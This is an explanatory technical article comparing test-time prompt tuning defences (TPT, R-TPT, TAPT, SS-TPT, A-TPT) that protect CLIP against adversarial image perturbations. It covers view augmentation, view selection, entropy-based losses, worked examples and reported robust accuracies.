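# Test-time prompt adaptation of CLIP against adversarial perturbations

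## CLIP, adversarial images and test-time prompt tuning

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It classifies an image by comparing it with short written descriptions, so a user can give it a new set of categories by naming them. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the specific task. However, an attacker can make CLIP answer wrongly almost every time by changing an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

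Test-time prompt adaptation is a family of defences against such attacks. The defender leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adjusts the prompt, which can be the words or learned vectors around a class name, or extra vectors added to the image input. The defender adjusts it on each unlabelled test image, or on a few of them, before the model gives its answer.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. One of its two encoders turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every true pair in a batch of 32,768 pairs and lowered that of every mismatched one. As a result, the vector for a photo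 of a dog is closer in direction to the vector for a sentence about a dog than to the vector for a sentence about a lorry.

Classification reuses that geometry. The user writes one sentence per class from a template, usually "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder converts the sentences into text features $g_1, \dots, g_C$. The image encoder converts the picture $x$ into an image feature $f$. The probability of class $c$ is then a softmax over the cosine similarities:

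$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, g_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(\cos(f, g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues learned it during training but capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.01 as the default in its defence. At that setting, a class whose similarity is 0.03 above a rival's gets about twenty times the rival's probability, since $e^{0.03/0.01} = e^3 \approx 20$. The temperature never changes which class ranks first, but it does change the model's confidence, which test-time methods mostly use to guide adaptation.

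Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. Each text feature is a direction, the class boundaries lie between these directions, and the image is a point on one side or the other. A user can compute the text features once and reuse them for every image, so over a whole dataset the text encoder adds almost no computation per image.

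Rewording the template moves the boundaries between classes. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, replacing bare class names with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text features from 80 different templates added another 3.5. Bare names do worse partly because they can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them.

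Choosing words is a clumsy way to control CLIP, though. The text encoder first converts its input into vectors, so prompt tuning drops the words and optimises the vectors directly. The four words "a photo of a" become four trainable vectors. In CLIP's base-size text encoder, each vector has 512 entries, so a tuned prompt has about two thousand numbers, compared with the encoder's 63 million parameters.

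### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

The term "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change to an image could alter a network's prediction at will. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including some with different numbers of layers or different training data.

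An adversarial perturbation usually counts as small if it changes each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Papers give $\varepsilon$ in units of 1/255 because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, no value changes by more than four steps, about 1.6% of the range. But the attacker may change all the values at once, and an input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has more than 150,000.

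The standard attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a repeated step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on the correct label $y$, $\theta$ is the weights, $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and changes each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. The attacker repeats these steps, often for 10 to 100 rounds. For CLIP, the loss is computed from the softmax above, so raising it moves the image feature away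 from the text feature of the true class and towards those of the other classes.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points inside the perturbation budget for each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes the attacker has the gradients of the network under attack, which limits its relevance when the defence alters the model after the attacker has finished.

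The two summary measures are clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, the share on attacked images. Robust accuracy measures performance against only one particular attack, so it is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps and the model that supplied the gradients.

Sheng and colleagues tested undefended CLIP on the object photographs of Caltech101. They used the ViT-B/16 version, whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer that reads the picture in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It classified 94.0% of the clean images correctly, but 0.0% after 100 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 4/255$.

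Over the eight datasets in the same comparison, average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 3.0%, and even the 3.0% overstates CLIP's robustness. All of it comes from Aircraft, a set of aeroplane photographs on which clean and robust accuracy are identical for every method in the table (23.9% for undefended CLIP), so the attack seems not to have taken effect there. Robust accuracy is 0.0% on the other seven datasets. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.0% on Aircraft for the same version of CLIP, under an attack with a quarter of that budget.

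A perturbation budget of 1/255 is enough to remove most of CLIP's accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD at that size reduced the accuracy of undefended ViT-B/16 to 21.3% on Caltech101 and to an average of 4.5% over eleven datasets. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, cut the average to 0.1%. Fu's (2026) survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, also reports that a budget of 1/255 is enough to make CLIP's predictions collapse.

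### The original test-time prompt tuning

The defences adapt test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which was not developed to counter attacks. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to fit a prompt to each image without the labelled examples that earlier prompt tuning had needed. Because a test image has no label, TPT uses a loss that penalises the model for giving different answers to altered copies of the same image.

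TPT starts from the prompt "a photo of a", held as four adjustable vectors. It makes 63 augmented views of the test image by random resized cropping, which cuts out a random part and scales it up to full size, and adds the original to make a batch of 64. CLIP predicts a class distribution for each view. Some crops miss the object, and their predictions tend to be uncertain. TPT therefore ranks the views by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy, about six views.

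The next step averages the predictions of the kept set $B$ and computes the entropy of the average, known as the marginal entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c, \qquad \bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} p_c(x_b)$$

The marginal entropy is low only when CLIP's predictions for the views are confident and agree. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one view and "dog" 0.9 for another, the average is close to an even split and the loss is high, even though both predictions are confident. TPT computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the four prompt vectors and takes one optimiser step with a learning rate of 0.005. CLIP then classifies the original image with the updated prompt. TPT resets the prompt to "a photo of a" before the next image, so one image does not affect the prediction for another.

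Shu and colleagues supported their choice to tune only the prompt by comparing it with updating the whole model, the text encoder alone and the image encoder alone. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and updating the image encoder the smallest, which fits earlier evidence that fine-tuning an image encoder distorts its pre-trained features. A second optimiser step added only 0.4 points of accuracy, and gains levelled off at around 64 views.

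TPT was designed for natural shifts in the data, meaning changes of source or style that arise without an adversary. It was tested on four variants of ImageNet: a freshly collected test set, artistic renditions, black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A's creators call its images "natural adversarial examples", but they are unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassified. With ViT-B/16, TPT raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.87% to 54.77%, and the average over the four variants from 57.2% to 60.81%. The gain was smaller on ten specialised datasets covering subjects such as flowers, cars and textures, from 63.58% to 65.10%.

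*Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025), a later paper on clean images, describes how tuning on unlabelled data alone can bias the optimisation and lead to overconfident wrong answers. A loss that rewards confidence does so whether or not the answer is right.

An attack makes CLIP confident in a wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues ran TPT on images attacked with seven PGD steps at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, using a ResNet-50 version of CLIP (an older convolutional design). Average robust accuracy over eight datasets rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. Without the suspect Aircraft column, the averages are about 0.5% and 1.7%. TPT did not help on ViT-B/16 at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, where robust accuracy was 3.0% for undefended CLIP and 2.9% with TPT.

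Sheng and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the attacked original often produces a low-entropy prediction, so it passes the confidence filter and distorts the average that the other views must match. Second, tuning a text prompt does not move the image feature and shifts the class boundaries only slightly, while the attack has pushed the feature far from the correct side.

Their results with other attacks fit the second explanation. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, so it should leave images close to the decision boundary, where a slight shift can still correct some of the predictions. TPT raised robust accuracy against DeepFool from 0.4% to 10.8% on the Flowers102 dataset and from 7.6% to 24.4% on the DTD texture dataset. Both results are still far below CLIP's clean accuracy.

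### A robust prompt before deployment, or a new one for each query

When defenders first turned prompts against attackers, they did the work in advance. Adversarial prompt tuning (APT) learns one prompt from attacked, labelled training images and then freezes it. The case for tuning prompts at all, as Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) recount in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, rests on an earlier finding that CLIP's robustness changes a lot with the prompt used at inference. APT replaces the words of the template with learned vectors and solves a problem with two nested parts:

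$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y; P)$$

In the inner maximisation, PGD attacks each training image $x$ with label $y$ by searching within the perturbation budget for the version $x'$ that gives the highest loss under the current prompt $P$. The outer minimisation adjusts the prompt to reduce the loss on those images. The two steps alternate over many passes through the data. Mądry and colleagues had used the same scheme to train the weights of whole networks. APT trains only the prompt, which takes much less computation.

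Both approaches leave CLIP's weights fixed. After APT, the same fixed prompt is used for every image, whereas in test-time tuning the defender recomputes the prompt for each image from the image itself.

APT needs labeled images for the target task, typically between one and sixteen per class. This conflicts with the appeal of CLIP, which is that a user can name new classes on the spot. Wang and colleagues add that a learned prompt fits the data it was trained on and transfers poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Yang and colleagues, who work on training-time methods themselves, agree that a prompt learned from a small set of attacked images can overfit and lose accuracy on new images, both clean and attacked. Test-time tuning needs no labels for the user's task, but it can rely only on the model's own predictions.

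APT tunes its prompt once, before deployment, and then runs as fast as plain CLIP. Test-time tuning skips that step but is slower at inference. It can't compute the text features once and reuse them, because each new prompt requires new features for every class, and the gradient must also pass back through the text encoder. For the original TPT, Shu and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.10 for a hand-written prompt.

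Sheng and colleagues compared APT with their own test-time method on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. APT took 208 seconds to train with four labelled images per class, while the test-time method took 0.58 seconds per image, so the test-time method takes more time in total after about 360 images. Their robust accuracies were close, at 39.4% for APT and 41.0% for the test-time method. The time comparison slightly favours APT, because the 208 seconds appear to cover only prompt training and not the earlier adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder.

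Fine-tuning of that kind is the heavier alternative to both. *Robust CLIP* (2024), for example, retrains the image encoder on attacked images so that their features stay close to the original CLIP's features for the clean versions. Fu also lists a separate group of training-free defences, which clean up the image or its features without tuning anything.

Two papers started research on test-time prompt tuning to defend CLIP against adversarial images. Wang and colleagues released TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) in November 2024, and Sheng and colleagues released R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) in April 2025. Both appeared at CVPR 2025, and each team presents its method as the first of its kind.

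R-TPT stays close to TPT. It tunes four text vectors in a single step on 64 views, but it drops the part of the marginal entropy that pulls the views towards their average, and it predicts from a weighted combination of the views. TAPT tunes both image and text vectors and compares the image's features with statistics stored from ImageNet. It starts from a prompt that APT adversarially trained on ImageNet. TAPT therefore depends on labelled images and adversarial training, but only once and on a public dataset, and it needs no labels from the target task.

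Most published robust accuracies for such defences come from attacks on the undefended model, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on plain CLIP and the defended system then receives the perturbed image.

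## Making augmented views and choosing which to use

An attacker who targets plain CLIP fits the perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels. ViT-B/16 reads the image in fixed patches, so cropping and enlarging part of the attacked image moves the pixels into different patches. The resizing also blends neighbouring values, which can cancel parts of the perturbation. For example, if the attacker raised one value by four steps and lowered the next by four, averaging the two cancels both changes. The object usually remains recognisable, as a dog does when it is somewhat larger or off-centre.

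Sheng and colleagues' simplest baseline, plain ensembling, does no prompt tuning and averages CLIP's predictions over all the views with equal weights. On ViT-B/16 at ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy was 74.7% on Caltech101 and averaged 35.2% over the seven datasets on which undefended CLIP scored zero. R-TPT, which tunes the prompt and weights the views unequally, reached an average of 43.7% over the same seven. Plain ensembling therefore gives about four-fifths of R-TPT's gain in robust accuracy, at least against an attacker who did not plan for the views.

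The copies also lose information. On clean images, the same ensembling lowered average accuracy over eight datasets from 61.4% to 58.4%. More than half of that drop comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 42.2% to 28.2%. This is probably because the label of a satellite image often describes the whole scene, so a crop from a picture labelled "river" may show only fields. Sheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

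Cropping is also risky when the classes resemble one another. Hai, Wang and Wei (2026) argue in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* that randomly editing image regions destroys the parts that distinguish similar categories. For example, a crop of a cat's flank still shows a cat but may not show its breed.

### Recipes for making the views

For TAPT, Wang and colleagues keep the original TPT's recipe of random resized crops and add horizontal flips.

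R-TPT uses AugMix, a 2020 method that applies several short chains of simple operations to an image, such as rotating it, shearing it or reducing its number of colour levels, then blends the results with one another and with the original. The blend changes colours and outlines across the whole picture, whereas a crop mainly changes which part is visible. R-TPT evidently crops images as well, since Sheng and colleagues list background left over after cropping among the causes of bad views.

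*SS-TPT* (stability and suitability-guided test-time prompt tuning; Kim and Um, 2026) first makes ordinary augmented views, 15 by default, and then makes one weakly altered copy of each. It rotates the copy by at most 5 degrees, shifts it by up to 4% and rescales it by up to 8%, then applies slight colour changes, blur and noise, each with a probability of one half. The copies are used only to score the views, since a view whose prediction changes after such a small alteration probably isn't trustworthy.

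Kim and Um removed the weak alterations one at a time on Caltech101, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP at ε = 1/255. The full recipe gave a robust accuracy of 81.0%. Without the rotation, shift and rescaling, accuracy fell to 77.2%. Removing colour changes, blur or noise instead lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points. Adding a horizontal flip to the full recipe lowered it to 80.5%. Kim and Um suggest that flipping changes the meaning of some images, such as those with text or asymmetric objects. Flips are still a standard part of TAPT's recipe.

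The published scores of TAPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT cannot show which way of making and choosing views is best, because the three defences also differ in their losses and in how they combine predictions.

### Selecting views by confidence

TAPT and R-TPT use the confidence filter from TPT (Shu et al.), which keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy. SS-TPT keeps the three lowest-entropy views out of 16. On clean images, the filter mostly removes crops that miss the object.

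Entropy falls as the leading class gets further ahead, whether or not that class is correct. With 100 classes, a temperature of 0.01 and all the other classes tied, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity gives the leading class a probability of about 17%, while a lead of 0.10 gives it more than 99%. An attack can create a large lead for a wrong class on the exact image it was computed for. Cropping weakens the perturbation, so the correct class may regain only a small lead. Selecting the views with the lowest entropy then favors the attacked original over crops that CLIP classifies correctly.

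Kim and Um tested confidence as a guide more directly. SS-TPT's loss includes a consistency term, which pulls each view's prediction towards a reference, and they compared six ways of choosing that reference on attacked Caltech101 images:

- the prediction of one randomly chosen view;
- the equal-weight average over all views;
- the prediction of the most confident view;
- the prediction of the view with the highest SS-TPT score;
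- an average weighted by those scores;
- the same weighted average, but leaving out the view that is being adjusted.

Of the six choices of reference, the most confident view was the worst, behind even a view picked at random. The three choices based on SS-TPT's scores did much better, and the leave-one-out average did best.

Low-entropy selection can still be useful despite this result. Kim and Um also found that robust accuracy was 81.0% when they applied the consistency term only to the three most confident views, compared with 79.1% when they applied it to all views. The two findings are compatible because a bad reference misdirects every view, whereas one bad view among three contributes only a third of the loss.

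R-TPT and SS-TPT use the filter only in the tuning step. Both defences compute the final answer from all the views, with weights meant to limit the influence of the attacked original.

### How many views a defence needs

Each extra view requires more computation. The table shows how quickly robust accuracy (%) falls as the number of views shrinks, measured on Caltech101 with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP under seven PGD steps at ε = 1/255. The counts exclude the original image, which every method also uses.

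| Augmented views | Plain ensembling | R-TPT | SS-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| 15 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 17.6 | 23.6 | 52.3 |

The 63-view figures for ensembling and R-TPT come from Sheng and colleagues' R-TPT paper, and Kim and Um report identical values. Kim and Um reran both methods to get the 15-view and 1-view figures, and all the SS-TPT figures are also theirs. The two teams' attacks differed slightly in strength, since undefended CLIP scored 2.6% in Sheng and colleagues' test and 5.2% in Kim and Um's. Differences of two or three points between the first row and the others therefore mean little.

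Plain ensembling works less well with fewer views because the attacked original gets a larger share of the vote. Its share is 1/64 with 63 other views but half with only one, and in that case a confident wrong prediction usually outweighs a less confident correct one. R-TPT lost 10.5 points when the number of views dropped from 63 to 15, while SS-TPT lost 0.2.

SS-TPT's 52.3% with a single augmented view depends heavily on the weak copies. Its other score measures how close a view's features are to those of the other views. With only two images, the attacked original and its augmented view, that distance is the same for both, so only the test with weak copies can separate them.

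The gap between R-TPT and SS-TPT is much smaller on a Vision Transformer. With 15 views on ViT-B/16 at ε = 4/255, Kim and Um measured 78.5% for R-TPT and 81.5% for SS-TPT on Caltech101. Averaged over ten datasets, R-TPT scored 39.1% and SS-TPT 41.1%. Sheng and colleagues measured 82.0% for R-TPT on Caltech101 with 63 views, so using fewer views lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 points on this model, a third of the loss on ResNet-50.

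A similar difference appears on UCF101. When Sheng and colleagues cut R-TPT from 64 views to 16, its score fell only from 41.0% to 40.0%. Those figures match their results for ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer with larger patches. On ResNet-50, R-TPT scored 50.9% with 63 views in their paper but 40.5% with 15 in Kim and Um's rerun. A defender who uses a Vision Transformer can probably reduce the number of views with only a modest loss of accuracy, even with R-TPT.

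### Guiding the augmentation by attention

Hai and colleagues published a different approach, attention-guided test-time prompt tuning (A-TPT), in May 2026. It estimates which regions of the image matter for the classification, alters those regions and the rest at different strengths, and then tunes the prompt on the resulting views.

The estimate comes from the attention weights inside CLIP's image encoder. Each layer of a Vision Transformer updates every patch's vector by mixing in the vectors of the other patches, in proportions set by the attention weights. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from all the patches and becomes the image feature. Its attention weights on the patches give a rough map of the important regions.

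An existing technique, gradient attention rollout, sharpens this map. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a class's score with respect to that weight, then combines the layers. Hai and colleagues found that on attacked images the resulting map breaks up into scattered peaks. They replaced the gradient for each attention weight with a single weight per patch:

$$W_v = \frac{\left[\langle T_v, \nabla_{T_v} S\rangle\right]_+}{\sum_k \left[\langle T_k, \nabla_{T_k} S\rangle\right]_+}$$

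Here $T_v$ is the vector of patch $v$ as it enters a layer, $S$ is the score of the target class, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A patch gets a large weight if its vector contributes strongly to the class score. A-TPT scales the attention to each patch by this weight. It uses only the last two layers because the earlier ones add noise.

Hai and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a perturbation can change these weights by at most an amount proportional to ε. However, their analysis of the older signal also gives a change proportional to ε, so the proof does not show that the new signal is more stable. The target class is another difficulty, because a test image has no label and the class can only come from the model's own scores, which the attack has already distorted. The case for the new map therefore depends on the experiments.

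To build a view, A-TPT makes a gentle version $b_i$ of the image, by flipping and centre cropping, and a heavily altered AugMix version $\tilde{x}_i$. It computes the attention map on the gentle version, marks the fifth of the positions with the highest attention, and blends the two versions:

$$x_i = (1 - \lambda) \odot b_i + \lambda \odot \tilde{x}_i$$

The mixing strength $\lambda$ takes one value in high-attention regions and another everywhere else. The stated aim is to protect the high-attention regions and put most of the variety elsewhere, which would require a small $\lambda$ where attention is high. But the published settings are 0.8 for high-attention regions and 0.2 elsewhere, so the formula as printed alters the important regions most. The commands on the code page of SEU-VIPGroup's *A-TPT* use the same two numbers. The program may treat the value as the share of the gentle version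 to keep, or the method may work for a reason other than the one given. It would be safest to check the code before reusing these settings.

A-TPT then selects the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, takes one tuning step and combines the predictions of the selected views. It gives more weight to views with smoother attention maps, setting each weight proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the map's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring positions. Hai and colleagues chose this measure because views that show mostly background tend to have fragmented maps.

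On ViT-B/16, under a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255, A-TPT averaged 45.7% robust accuracy over eight datasets, and R-TPT averaged 39.9%. A-TPT's clean accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 61.1% for R-TPT and 61.4% for undefended CLIP. These averages include a corrected result for Aircraft, on which undefended CLIP now scores 0.0% under attack.

The gains over R-TPT only partly fit the idea that A-TPT helps by preserving fine detail. Robust accuracy rose by 10.3 points on Pets, whose classes are cat and dog breeds, and by 8.0 on Flowers102. But it rose by only 1.9 points on Aircraft, where the classes are also very similar. It rose by 8.5 points on UCF101, whose classes are actions.

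Hai and colleagues also switched the components on and off:

| Components in use | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ensembling | 31.8 | 58.4 |
| Guided augmentation and smoothness weights, with the older attention map | 32.3 | 59.1 |
| Refined map and smoothness weights | 38.1 | 62.4 |
| Refined map and guided augmentation | 41.6 | 62.7 |
| All three | 45.7 | 63.0 |

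With the older map, the other two components added almost nothing, which is the best evidence that the refined map locates something useful on attacked images. Guided augmentation then added 9.8 points to the baseline, but some of that gain may come from prompt tuning. Hai and colleagues describe the baseline as tuning the prompt and averaging the selected views, yet its scores on seven of the eight datasets are identical to those Sheng and colleagues reported for plain ensembling without tuning. Sheng and colleagues found that tuning added 3.0 points to plain ensembling on ResNet-50, so the augmentation itself could have added less than 9.8 points.

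On ResNet-50, A-TPT had almost no advantage over R-TPT, averaging 35.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet and its four variants against R-TPT's 35.4%. ResNet-50 has only one attention layer, at the very end, so its attention map may be too coarse to help. Another possible reason is that these images are more general than those in the eight-dataset test. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

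A-TPT loses little robust accuracy with fewer views than the default of 64. On Pets with ViT-B/16, robust accuracy was 70.5% with 64 views, 70.1% with 32 and 69.8% with 16.

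## Choosing the loss that updates the prompt

Once a defence has chosen its views, it updates the prompt, usually with a single gradient step. The original TPT minimises marginal entropy, which is low when the predictions from the selected views are confident and agree with one another. Sheng and colleagues argue that encouraging agreement does harm under attack, so R-TPT minimises only the part of the loss that depends on confidence. Kim and Um's SS-TPT still encourages agreement but changes the prediction that each view is compared with.

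### The two parts of marginal entropy

Let $B$ be the set of selected views, $p^b$ the prediction for view $b$, and $\bar p$ the average of those predictions. The marginal entropy is $\mathcal{H}(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$. The $\bar p_c$ outside the logarithm is the mean of the views' probabilities for class $c$, so the sum over classes can run view by view:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b}\sum_{c} p^b_c \log \bar p_c$$

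Next, replace $\log \bar p_c$ with $\log p^b_c - \log (p^b_c / \bar p_c)$, which has the same value. The sum then splits in two:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b} \mathcal{H}(p^b) + \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b} \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The first part is the pointwise entropy, the average of the views' separate entropies. It falls when each view becomes more confident, whatever the other views predict. The second part, the consistency term, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the consistency term is zero only when all the selected views give identical predictions.

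The two losses are also the same when the filter selects only one view. A filter that keeps the 10% most confident of 16 views keeps one or two, so the choice of loss matters mainly when a defence makes many views or uses a looser filter.

### R-TPT's case for dropping the consistency term

Sheng and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. On a clean image, the low-entropy views give similar predictions, so the consistency term is small and removing it changes little.
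2. An attacked original that passes the filter gives a prediction very different from those of the crops and distorts the average.
3. The consistency term pulls the crops towards the distorted average, which wastes the information they contain.
4. Pointwise entropy has no such pull, and it concentrates on the crops because their entropy is higher.

R-TPT therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \mathcal{H}(p^b)$$

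A two-class example illustrates the claim about clean images. If two crops predict (0.90, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.20), the marginal entropy is 0.423 nats, and the consistency term accounts for only 0.010 of that.

Whether the attacked original passes the filter depends on the attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has flipped, which tends to produce a confident, low-entropy error. DeepFool images stay close to the class boundary, where entropy is high, so the filter may well reject them.

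### A worked example with two classes

The claims about the distorted average concern the direction of the update. Suppose the classes are "right" and "wrong", and the filter keeps two views. CLIP predicts (0.02, 0.98) for the attacked original and (0.80, 0.20) for a crop, so the average is (0.41, 0.59). The marginal entropy is 0.677 nats, the sum of a pointwise entropy of 0.299 and a consistency term of 0.378.

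A view's prediction depends on the difference between the two classes' logits, the scores that go into the softmax. If $p_i$ is view $i$'s probability for the right class, the lead of that class is $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. Assume that the prompt update adds the same amount $\delta$ to both views' leads. Raising $\delta$ then changes $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$, and raising $p_i$ changes the view's entropy at the rate $-\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient, and gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. For pointwise entropy the step in $\delta$ is proportional to

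$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and for marginal entropy it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of the right class, here 0.41. A positive value is a move towards the right class. The formulas differ only in the logarithm: pointwise entropy uses each view's own lead, and marginal entropy uses the lead in the average for every view.

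| | Attacked original | Crop | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right class | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 (average) |
| Entropy | 0.098 | 0.500 | 0.299 (mean) |
| KL divergence from the average | 0.437 | 0.318 | 0.378 (mean) |
| Contribution to the pointwise step | −0.038 | +0.111 | +0.073 (sum) |
| Contribution to the marginal step | −0.004 | −0.029 | −0.033 (sum) |

For the pointwise step, the attacked original contributes half of 0.0196 × (−3.892) and the crop contributes half of 0.16 × 1.386. The crop's term is larger, so the step goes towards the right class. For the marginal step, both views' terms use the average's lead of −0.364, so the step goes towards the wrong class. Almost all of this step comes from the crop, which had favoured the right class. This matches Sheng and colleagues' description of the consistency term pulling the crops towards a misleading average.

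The attacked original has little effect on the pointwise entropy step because the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ approaches zero as a prediction nears certainty. If the attack were stronger and the prediction for the original were (0.001, 0.999), its contribution to that step would shrink from −0.038 to about −0.003, but the image would still supply half of the average. A view has the largest effect on the pointwise step when its confidence is about 82%.

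### When the two losses agree

The marginal-entropy step goes in the wrong direction only if the average prediction favours the wrong class. If the filter keeps the attacked view, which gives the right class 0.02, and two crops that each give it 0.80, the average rises to 0.54. Both steps then go in the right direction, with +0.018 for marginal entropy and +0.122 for pointwise entropy. R-TPT and TPT usually keep about six views. If one is the attacked view and five are crops, the marginal step goes in the wrong direction only when the crops' average probability for the right class is below about 0.60. So the harm that Sheng and colleagues describe requires the crops to favour the right class weakly or not at all, or more than one selected view to be misclassified.

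Pointwise entropy can also fail. With the attacked original at 0.02 and a single crop, the losses differ in the way described above only when the crop gives the right class a probability between about 0.58 and 0.98. Below 0.58, the crop is too uncertain to outweigh the attacked view, and both steps go towards the wrong class. Above 0.98, the crop is the more confident view, so it has less influence and the attacked view determines the pointwise step. At 0.99, the pointwise step is −0.015, while the marginal step is slightly positive. Pointwise entropy favours the less certain view, so its advantage depends on the attacked image being the most confident of the selected views.

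The equal-shift assumption also hides something. A text prompt changes the class features $g_c$, and each view's lead changes according to its own image feature $f_i$:

$$\Delta(\text{lead}_i) \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\, f_i \cdot (\Delta g_{\text{right}} - \Delta g_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here the features have length one, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Two crops with similar features will shift by similar amounts, but an attacked image's features can be far from theirs. Hai and colleagues plotted the features of attacked images and their clean originals and found that the two sets differed greatly.

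A single update could raise the crop's confidence in the right class and the attacked view's confidence in the wrong one. This would lower pointwise entropy for both views, but marginal entropy would penalise it because the views still disagree. The update is harmless if the defence later gives the attacked view little weight, but useless if the defence classifies using the attacked image alone.

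The size of the gradient matters less than the example suggests, because R-TPT and SS-TPT both take one step with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient for each parameter. Adam's first step moves every number in the prompt by roughly the learning rate of 0.005, whether the gradient is large or small. So a loss with a weak gradient in the wrong direction can do as much damage as one with a strong gradient.

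### SS-TPT's reply: keep consistency, change the reference

Kim and Um do not dispute that agreeing with a corrupted average is harmful. Their objection is that R-TPT discards the consistency term altogether, when the fault lies in the reference. SS-TPT combines its two scores for each view $i$ into a weight $w_i$. The reference for view $i$ is the weighted average of the other views' predictions:

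$$\hat p^{(-i)} = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, p^j}{\sum_{j \ne i} w_j}$$

Leaving out view $i$ prevents it from agreeing with itself. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\left[\mathcal{H}(p^i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^i \,\|\, \hat p^{(-i)}\right)\right]$$

where $B$ holds the three views with the lowest entropy and $\lambda$ is 1. At that setting, entropy and KL divergence combine into $-\sum_c p^i_c \log \hat p^{(-i)}_c$ for each view, which is the marginal entropy formula with $\bar p$ replaced by the new reference. SS-TPT's loss is therefore TPT's loss with a different target.

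Adding a second crop that predicts (0.70, 0.30) to the earlier example shows the effect of the weights. With equal weights, the reference for the first crop is the average of the attacked original's 0.02 and the second crop's 0.70, or 0.36, so the loss pulls the first crop's prediction towards the wrong class. If the attacked original has a twentieth of each crop's weight, the reference rises to 0.67 and this pull disappears.

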